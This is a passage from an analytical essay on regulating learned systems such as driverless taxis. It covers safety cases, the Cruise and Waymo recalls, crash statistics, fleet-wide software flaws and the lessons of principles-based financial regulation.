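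An assessor can check these requirements on a track without knowing anything about the network. A car that hits the target vehicle from ten metres fails, however good the manufacturer's documents are. But the method depends on narrow operating conditions. On a motorway, most dangers come from other vehicles that brake, cut in or stand still, and engineers can describe each with a few speeds and distances. Nobody has a comparable formula for a child who may run out from between parked cars.

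From the start, Regulation 157 combined prescriptive rules with a requirement for freedom from unreasonable risk and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles were similarly mixed, supplementing tests with documents because of the systems' complexity, according to the text on EUR-Lex. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to Regulation 157 that cover safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so the older regulation is moving towards the newer ones.

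The newer approach might have kept more of the older tests. A city taxi also drives behind other cars, and a fixed test of how it responds when a car cuts in would reveal some bad systems with little effort. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79 per cent of American adults at least somewhat supported a similar idea, a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle detects and responds to people and objects as well as a human driver.

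### The American position

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley points out that the UN texts instead let a manufacturer argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. American law also uses the words "unreasonable risk", but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, mostly applies them when it investigates defects in vehicles already on the road.

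The United States supported the global regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries should then start their national processes for adopting all or part of it, or give written reasons why they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as federal regulations, though the text may influence them.

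For now, NHTSA reviews some vehicles in advance because they need exemptions from existing standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way of granting these exemptions. The agency used to set one list of conditions for the life of the vehicle. It can now issue an operating authorisation that covers what the system can currently do, then widen or change it later. This suits a learned system that developers keep retraining. But a driverless taxi built from an ordinary car that still meets every standard needs no exemption, so its developer can launch it without showing NHTSA a safety case.

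The agency has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. Consumer Reports wants any American version to require independent assessment, warning that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

### How safety cases go wrong

Independent review does not guarantee a sound safety case either. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from design decisions made between about 1969 and 1989.

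BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear when it presented the work as complete. The fire hazard in question was among those left unresolved. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, both failed to stop this. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

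Engineers could inspect the Nimrod's pipes and tanks, and its analysts had listed the fatal hazard. Its loss is therefore evidence about motives and supervision, and shows little about hazards that nobody can list. It is still a bad sign for the driverless taxi, because if three organisations can overlook an unresolved hazard on a list, they can easily accept a weak argument that the list covers enough hazards.

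#### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages such mistakes. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports this and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hazard analysis has traditionally had the opposite aim of finding out how the system could hurt somebody, and Leveson wants regulators to keep that aim.

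Her objection is especially strong for the claim about the search. A team that believes its taxi is safe can easily collect genuine records of workshops, simulations and test miles, but it has less reason to ask what kinds of hazard those methods would miss. The company may have driven the test miles on its usual routes, and the workshops may have included no wheelchair users.

#### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

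Leveson also pointed out how little evidence there was that safety cases work. In a later study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits. Such a study can show why engineers value safety cases, but it can't compare accident rates with and without them.

The British offshore industry is an obvious place to look. It has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the 1992 regulations. But there had been only one in the 25 years or so of production before them. If disasters kept occurring at that average rate, the chance of having none in the next 34 years would be:

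e^(−34/25) ≈ 0.26

A clean record of this length would happen about one time in four even if safety cases had no effect. Other things also changed, including the regulator. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE in 1991. Safety cases may have helped a great deal, but this record isn't enough to show that they did.

#### The defenders' replies

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short and having people who know the aircraft write them. These changes would address much of what went wrong on the Nimrod, where the documents were long and few people seem to have read them critically.

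Defenders also say that every approval rests on an argument, even if nobody writes it down. Michael Holloway of NASA showed this in *Explicate '78* (2015), which set out the unstated safety case behind DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Engineers who follow the standard accept that argument without having to think about it. That causes little trouble while products resemble those the standard was written for, but a neural network does not. If the argument is written down, an assessor can at least see where the old reasoning no longer applies.

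The reply to Leveson is to make safety-case authors search for objections to their own claims. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, build a case by listing reasons to doubt each claim, which they call defeaters, and then trying to remove them. Bloomfield and Rushby use defeaters in their method, Assurance 2.0, partly to counter confirmation bias. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* recommends developing the argument alongside the vehicle. Engineers can then find gaps while they can still change the design, rather than just before launch, when they are more likely to reword the argument.

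These are good answers to the charge of bias, but none supplies the missing evidence about accidents. They also work only if someone competent seriously looks for defeaters. The company's engineers know the system best but want to launch it, so much of this work falls to the assessor.

### Reading a case for what would defeat it

Goodenough and colleagues distinguish doubts about a claim, about its evidence and about the reasoning that connects the two. An assessor can raise all three kinds of doubt about the taxi company's claim that its search for hazards was good enough.

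The simplest approach is to look for a hazard the company missed. The assessor might suggest a police officer directing traffic with a torch, or a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. If an outsider can find three missing hazards in an afternoon, the company's claim to have found the hazards is false, and adding those three to the list does not make the claim true. The company has to explain why it missed them in its search.

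The evidence may be weaker than it looks. The two million test miles might include only 10,000 in heavy rain, and the log might omit the worst events. If the taxi records a near miss only when its detector reports a person, it will not record a near miss with someone it failed to detect. The assessor should ask for a sample of raw recordings that have been checked for missed pedestrians, either by people or with a separate sensor.

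Sound evidence can also fail to support the conclusion. For example, three months without a new hazard mean little if the taxis kept repeating the same routes.

#### How would the company know it had missed something?

One check is to have two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all hazards, the total is about:

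50 ÷ (2/3) = 75

Together the teams have found 70 hazards, so about five remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, both teams will find the obvious hazards and may miss the strange ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A small estimate is therefore weak support for ending the search, although a large one is still a good reason to continue.

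The answer is harder to get when the company did not train the system. Britain has begun to consider whether authorities should approve driving systems separately from vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the British paper, this would avoid assessing the same system again for every model of car, but suppliers may withhold information and legal responsibility may become unclear. A carmaker that has never seen the training data cannot say which people are missing from it, so the assessor would need to question the supplier directly.

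#### What would have stopped the launch?

The company should have decided before its final tests which results would delay the release, such as more than two new types of dangerous event in the last 500,000 miles. The assessor can check the date of that decision and ask whether the company has ever delayed a release or narrowed its operating conditions because of a result. If the company set the limit after seeing the data, or raised it after a third type occurred, passing is much weaker evidence of safety.

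This matters because a test that almost any taxi would pass is worth very little. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that the taxi is acceptable or unacceptable. An acceptable taxi would pass a test 99 per cent of the time. If an unacceptable one would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence from 50 per cent to:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52 per cent

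If an unacceptable taxi would pass only 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 91 per cent. A long safety case may consist largely of easy tests, which often fail together, so adding more may not help much. The assessor would do better to thoroughly check the few results that could have gone badly for the company.

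## Finding and correcting failures after release

The taxi company's safety case ended with a promise to correct whatever the company had missed. Keeping that promise means noticing the failure, reporting it, recognising it as a defect, fixing it and showing that the fix works. Driverless taxi companies in the United States have gone through this process several times, and federal files record much of what happened.

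### From an incident to a recall

Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In 2023, a company had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send a fuller account. The order does not cover traffic offences that hurt nobody. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that a mandatory crash report prompted the investigation. But the agency learned from the media that a Waymo taxi had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025 without hitting anyone, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

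NHTSA can then demand records, but the company usually decides for itself whether it has a safety defect. If it decides that it does, it must notify the agency within five working days and provide a remedy. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance, but it can open an investigation, called a recall query, if it later doubts that the remedy works. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, so nobody has to bring a car in. Most driverless taxis have no federal approval to revoke, so the quickest way to take them off the road is for a state such as California to suspend the company's operating permit.

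The new UN rules will also require manufacturers to report some dangerous events that fall short of a crash, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance on the thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has presented research on warning signs that regulators could track. In a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. However, this measure would miss a taxi that slowly passes a school bus on an empty road. Monitoring therefore still needs a list of what to count, but the list can consist of bad outcomes without their causes.

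### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman crossing the road ahead against the signal walked across the taxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

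- 4.8 before: The taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan crossed, but its software did not consider that they might collide.
- 2.9 before: The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph.
- 2.0 before: The taxi lost track of her, and afterwards detected her only intermittently.
- 0.8 before: She entered the taxi's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided her.
- 0: The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Its software classified the collision as a side impact.
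- 1.8 after: The taxi stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over.

It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped because its software detected that a wheel was slipping. She survived with severe injuries.

Analysts could easily have listed the effect of the Cruise accident, a car moving off with a person underneath, even though few would have listed the whole sequence that led to it. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" for the scenario, but the company had designed the software to choose between pulling over and staying put after a collision, so its engineers must have known that pulling over was sometimes wrong. They could have asked what would happen if the software misjudged where the impact had occurred.

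The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. As in the Tempe crash, the components worked as designed in a situation the design could not handle. The fallback was weak because it depended on identifying what the car had hit. Koopman suggests that the taxi should have waited briefly for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already moving.

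#### How the regulators found out

The remote staff saw and heard the collision, and an internal Cruise message described the dragging before 4 a.m. the next day. More than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging by the time it met regulators that day. Yet Cruise omitted it from both its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

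Cruise then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 10 to 100 times per billion miles. Britain's roads have about 90 deaths and serious injuries per billion miles from all causes. At the high end of Cruise's range, the flaw alone could therefore be about as dangerous as all those causes combined, although not every such collision would injure somebody. Yet by the rule of three, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out a flaw that frequent.

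The company reported that the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software. It installed the update on test cars with safety drivers but never returned to driverless service, so nobody found out whether the fix worked without them.

The recall covered only what the taxi did after a collision. Koopman also criticised its behaviour beforehand. It had sped up while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. NHTSA had been investigating the broader subject of caution around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating.

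NHTSA penalised Cruise for its reports, not for the crash. Under a consent order in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to submit a plan for complying with the reporting order, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Cruise Agrees to Consent Order with NHTSA for Failure to Comply*. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

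### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Passing one was therefore an easy failure to foresee, and Waymo had designed its taxis to avoid it. It was much harder to foresee how the taxis would come to do it anyway.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to two features that were harmless separately. Waymo's software is designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The updated software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and made the taxi drive on.

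Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later identified the first event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October based only on the media report from Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened already.

By then Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in such events. The company updated its taxis between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

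NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the failure modes and failure mechanisms behind the incidents. It also asked how often each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus. The agency was requesting the traditional engineering analysis, but for one failure that had already happened on the road. It used its power to demand information, while the citations came from ordinary traffic law. Neither the request nor the citations depended on anyone being hurt.

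#### Did the fix hold?

The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a taxi set off while a student was crossing. "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended," the district wrote in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a Waymo taxi that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The taxi asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The update had addressed a cause in the software, but this time the taxi drove on because of the assistant's answer, so a fix can work for the cause it targets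 and still leave the hazard in place.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

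That majority shows that the fix was incomplete, though it may still have helped. The flawed release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles, before the fix was complete. Waymo's published totals imply that the fleet then drove at least 100 million miles in 2026, more than five times as far. Even if the update had prevented four out of five failures, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after it. To judge how well the fix worked, NHTSA needs the rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, which is presumably why it asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

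### The crash record of driverless fleets

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good, including in the most independent comparison so far. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, but people don't report all of theirs to the police. So for *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

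Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. If the 64 crashes occurred independently, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 per cent. That interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in judging which crashes a person would have reported.

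The other large comparisons involve Waymo itself. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's latest figures appear in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

| Authors | Driverless miles | Comparison | Reduction |
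| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same cities | 68 per cent in crashes, 81 per cent in injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | 88 per cent for property damage, 92 per cent for injury |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newest cars | 86 per cent for property damage, 90 per cent for injury |
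| Waymo | 271 million | Human benchmark for injury crashes | 82 per cent |

These studies used different measures and were done by people with different interests, but all found that the taxis crash much less often than human drivers. The benefit varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the taxis' crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

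The difference from human drivers also varies by type of crash. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes and ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. Other drivers hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often, which makes sense because a taxi has less control over the car behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. This method needs no mileage figures, but it cannot show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

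The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits on the IIHS results. Waymo's taxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate however well they drive, because fewer people are in them to be hurt. The driverless taxis also did not use freeways during the study, although freeways account for 22 per cent of the human drivers' police-reported crashes. A good record on city streets was therefore weak evidence of safety on freeways, and Waymo later had to recall its taxis for entering freeway construction zones.

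### When the average hides a failure

Waymo's latest figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes over the same 271 million miles, while the taxis had about 185. For the roughly 18 million miles driven with the flawed school bus software, those rates give 68 crashes for human drivers and 12 for the taxis. If a taxi had hit one child at a bus stop in those nine weeks, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82 to about 80.5 per cent. Random variation would easily hide such a change. In fact no taxi hit a child while passing a bus, so the failures did not affect the crash figures.

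The main ways of writing a safety goal lead to different conclusions about these failures.

| Kind of goal | Treatment of the school bus failures |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer crashes than an average driver | The fleet meets the goal |
| Behaviour of a careful and competent driver | The taxi falls short every time it passes a bus illegally |
| Safety so far as reasonably practicable | The company must justify not taking a precaution, such as keeping taxis away from schools at certain hours |
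| Control of reasonably foreseeable risks | Passing a bus is foreseeable, but the company may be excused for missing this cause until the first incident |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act contains versions of the first two goals, and Waymo's record shows that a fleet can do well on one while failing the other. The result also depends on which human driver the fleet is compared with. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, and before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. The taxis may well have done better than average drivers even in this situation, but a careful driver would have waited.

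Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, wants regulators to judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video. This is good advice for deciding whether a fleet is safer than people, but regulators looking for defects should also consider single incidents. One media report about one taxi led NHTSA to investigate a problem that the crash figures could not show.

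### One flaw in every car

Human drivers also make systematic mistakes, but their habits differ, and a driver who misunderstands a rule affects only one car. Every taxi running the same software shares its flaws. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five taxis in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on one day in April 2026. In May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction, also on one day. These twelve errors should not be counted as independent, because the same two situations could have caused any taxi in the fleet to fail.

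The harm such a flaw does before the company fixes it depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a flaw injures somebody once every 10 million miles, and the company needs eight weeks from the first injury to update every car, as long as Waymo took after its first known school bus event. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that about 2,000 taxis were driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each.

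| Fleet | Miles in eight weeks | Further injuries expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 taxis | 16 million | 1.6 |
| 20,000 taxis | 160 million | 16 |

The larger fleet would expose the flaw ten times sooner, but each week of delay would do ten times as much harm. A response time that is tolerable for a small fleet may therefore be too long for a large one running the same software. A company can reduce the harm by restricting its cars while it works on a fix. Waymo stopped freeway driving in May 2026 and began to resume it on 25 June, once it had started installing new software.

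Shared software also has a large advantage, because a whole fleet can be updated quickly. Waymo updated 3,067 taxis in 12 days to address the school bus failure. An ordinary recall relies on thousands of owners visiting a garage, which many never do, and there is no way to correct a bad habit in every human driver overnight.

#### New software, new failures

But an update caused the school bus failure. The feature for priority vehicles had worked without this problem until Waymo changed the prediction software. Waymo has not published how much of that software is learned, and ordinary programs can also interact badly. Retraining makes such failures harder to anticipate because it can change any of a network's responses.

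A company can turn each past failure into a permanent test for later versions. Such a test would probably catch a release that reintroduced the school bus failure, but tests based on past failures offer little protection against new ones. After an earlier collision, Cruise updated software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles and determined that the scenario would not recur, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). That may have been right, but it had no bearing on the crash in San Francisco about six months later.

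Regulators must decide whether an update needs a new approval. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed letting authorities audit how a manufacturer develops, tests and monitors its AI instead of re-approving each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would prevent long delays to urgent fixes. But an audit might not have found the school bus flaw, which arrived in a routine release from a company that already had testing and monitoring procedures. Regulators could compromise by letting urgent fixes through quickly but requiring more evidence for releases that change how a car predicts or reacts to people.

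### The public as test population

Correcting failures in use means somebody is exposed to them first. The passengers chose to ride in the taxi, but the woman in San Francisco and the students in Austin did not choose to be exposed. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that it then had ample warning of this because its driverless taxis repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. On this view, Cruise saved money by exposing the public to failures it had not yet discovered.

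Companies can answer that every new driver and every new car also exposes the public to unknown risks, and that delay causes harm too. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its taxis off the road would have led to more than 800 additional injury crashes. This is a strong argument for allowing the fleet as a whole, but it does not justify a particular risk that the company could easily remove. The taxis would have kept nearly all of their safety advantage if they had avoided bus stops for an hour or two each school day.

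Staged release is the more practical reply. A company can test new software with safety drivers, then put it in a few driverless cars, and extend it to the fleet only if nothing goes wrong. How much protection this gives depends on how often the flaw appears. Suppose 5 per cent of a fleet that drives two million miles a week uses the new version for two weeks. These cars cover 200,000 miles. If a flaw shows up once every 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

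1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86 per cent

If a failure occurs once every 10 million miles, as in the worse end of Cruise's estimate, the first group of cars has only a 2 per cent chance of encountering it. Those cars must also drive in the situations that trigger the failure. A trial during the school holidays would not show how the cars behave around school buses, however many miles they drove. Waymo's flawed release was about four weeks old when the company deployed it widely, and the first known failure came afterwards.

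Staged release therefore protects the public well against common failures and poorly against rare ones. For rare failures, how quickly a company restricts its cars after the first warning matters more. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students were usually picked up and dropped off. In an email on 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's chronology of the recall mentions the software update but no such restriction.

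## Supervising and enforcing an open-ended duty

When NHTSA asked Waymo why its taxis had passed stopped school buses, the company knew far more than the agency did. Bank supervisors have long had the same disadvantage, because banks invent products faster than anyone can write rules for them. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) tried to overcome it with principles-based regulation, in which firms and supervisors work out case by case what a broadly worded duty requires. One of the FSA's eleven principles required a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly".

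Broad duties can reach misconduct that no rule-maker foresaw. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for a scheme by five traders in its London office. Their program sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and they then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The scheme disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, so the FSA relied on two principles that required the bank to act with due care and to control its risks adequately. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2008) points out that nobody else in the market had envisaged such a strategy, so the FSA could not have acted if it had only specific rules.

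The case is encouraging for goal-setting rules, but the traders knew what their program would do, and a manager who asked them could have stopped it. Neither the factory using a hand detector nor the company that trained its network knows beforehand that it will miss an oily glove. To establish a breach of one of its principles, the FSA also had to prove some fault by the firm. Fault is much easier to prove against people who planned the harm than against a firm that trained and tested its network with ordinary care.

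### Principles on paper and in practice

Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation. In the formal kind, the rulebook contains broad principles, though inspectors may still enforce them like a checklist. In the substantive kind, supervisors discuss with firms what a duty is for, judge results, examine internal controls and usually negotiate before they punish. Supervisors can work this way with any rulebook. British Columbia's securities regulator adopted the approach even though the province never brought its principles-based statute into force. The third form, full principles-based regulation, combines the first two. The fourth, which Black calls polycentric, also relies on trade associations, consultants and other outsiders to interpret the principles.

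The 1974 Act provides the formal part of enforcement for workplaces in Great Britain. The rest depends on whether an inspector visits the factory and can discuss with its managers how the supplier trained the hand detector. Standards committees will probably do much of the interpreting of the duty, because they are likely to have more machine-learning specialists than a factory inspectorate.

Once the FSA had confirmed guidance written by industry, a firm could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, but the FSA would not use it as a "sword" against a firm that chose another method. For learned components, the shield is the riskier of the two, because a firm that has followed the guidance may not look for failures that the guidance does not cover.

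### An inspector at the power press

Black also describes seven paradoxes, or ways principles can have the opposite effect from what their supporters expect. Several would arise as soon as an inspector asked a firm to justify the camera on its power press.

The firm will want to know how safe is safe enough. Regulators tend to give general principles specific meanings for convenience. The rules of London's junior stock market set no minimum for the proportion of a company's shares available to the public, yet the exchange applied a rule of thumb of 10 per cent. Safety inspectors might similarly come to expect 3,000 trials without a missed hand. Only experienced suppliers would learn the number, and meeting it would prove little about safety in a factory with different lighting or gloves.

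A detailed rule would not necessarily make the duty clearer. Black argues that precise wording increases certainty only up to a point, because each added condition creates new gaps and possible inconsistencies. A duty becomes clear when firms, inspectors and courts share an understanding of what it requires. They have had decades to develop that understanding for fixed guards, but very little time to do so for trained detectors.

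Firms that are unsure what an inspector will accept tend to be cautious, often in the same way. When the FSA made firms show that they treated customers fairly, consultants sold them similar systems for showing it. At the press, caution could help if it meant keeping the light curtain. Uniformity would be more dangerous, because if every supplier bought its test images from one consultancy, every detector could pass its tests with the same gap. An inspector who saw the same reassuring report at each factory would have no reason to suspect the gap.

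The inspector also has to decide how severe to be. Principles lose credibility if nobody enforces them, but if the regulator punishes every small breach, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. An inspector will find it harder to argue from a principle than from a detailed rule. When a rule fixes the size of a fire door, the inspector and the firm have little to dispute. If the inspector says a safe system of work requires more photographs of gloves, the firm can reply that its engineers disagree, or that the last inspector raised no objection.

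Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's view that this sort of negotiation suits firms that mean well and know what they are doing, while firms that neither know nor care need plain rules. A factory that bought a camera-guarded press may mean well but know almost nothing about the network. An instruction to keep the light curtain would probably help it more than a conversation about training data.

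Broad duties also leave more decisions to the firm's own safety or compliance staff, who may not be strong enough to make them. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30 per cent of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle. A safety manager whose experience is with guards and switches would find it even harder to contradict engineers who say that the network is ready.

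Black considers trust the deepest difficulty. Firms must trust the regulator to apply the principles predictably, and the regulator must trust firms to pursue the principles' purpose. Principles can strengthen this trust but cannot work unless some already exists. An inspector who can take a machine apart does not need to trust its maker much, but one inspecting a neural network depends on the supplier's account of the training data and test results unless the law provides a way to check it.

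### Northern Rock and the banks' own models

The financial crisis destroyed much of the FSA's trust in banks. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, and the government nationalised it the following February. Black (2010) reports in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the FSA's monitoring of the bank, officially "close and continuous", was remote and occasional, while the FSA as a whole assumed that far more was going on. The Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, adds that the division responsible lost some 20 staff between 2004 and 2008.

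The cause was weak supervision, and the danger could have been listed in advance. According to a newspaper report that Ford cites, a 2004 FSA exercise had identified the risk Northern Rock posed to the financial system. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether a broad duty can govern unlisted failures.

Another part of the crisis is closer to the problem of learned components. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The banks underestimated rare, large losses and overvalued assets that were hard to sell. Seven SEC staff oversaw five banks, and they completed no inspections in the 18 months before one of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed. The SEC had accepted the results of models it was not checking, even though the data contained few examples of the events that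 mattered. More inspectors might have caught the overvalued assets, but it is less clear that they would have foreseen how the losses would spread.

Black and Ford drew different conclusions. Black wrote in 2010 that the loss of trust had dealt a "potentially fatal blow" to principles-based regulation as a way of supervising firms. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". But Black did not think broad wording was the problem. The FSA kept its eleven principles after the crisis. It had enforced fair treatment of customers very intrusively, and in 2007/08 it based 44 per cent of its enforcement actions on principles alone. Black suggested the FSA had arguably not been principles-based enough, because it never supervised the soundness of banks in the same way.

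Ford defends principles-based regulation on the condition that the regulator has enough staff and reliable information, can scrutinise that information independently, and has a healthy scepticism about industry. Ford would also keep some fixed rules. Canadian banks had to hold comparatively large amounts of capital and came through the financial crisis well, although other causes, such as a larger base of insured deposits, may partly explain this. If regulators cannot follow what firms are doing, firms will interpret a flexible duty in their own favour, and a crude limit may protect the public better.

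Ford sees such limits as temporary measures until regulators understand more. The equivalent for a learned component might be a ban on removing the light curtain, or a low speed limit for driverless cars near schools. Both measures limit harm even if nobody understands the network, but they reduce the flexibility that makes goal-setting rules attractive.

A duty can even be too vague to enforce. From 1995 to 1999, Montana required drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed, without giving a number. The state's Supreme Court held that the rule was so vague it violated the state constitution. Ford warns that speed limits and securities are not really analogous. The comparison with driverless cars is closer, because the UN's "competent and careful" driver standard is no more exact than Montana's rule. However, a carmaker can ask the approval authority what the standard means before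 selling a car, while a Montana driver learned what the rule meant when stopped by the police.

### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

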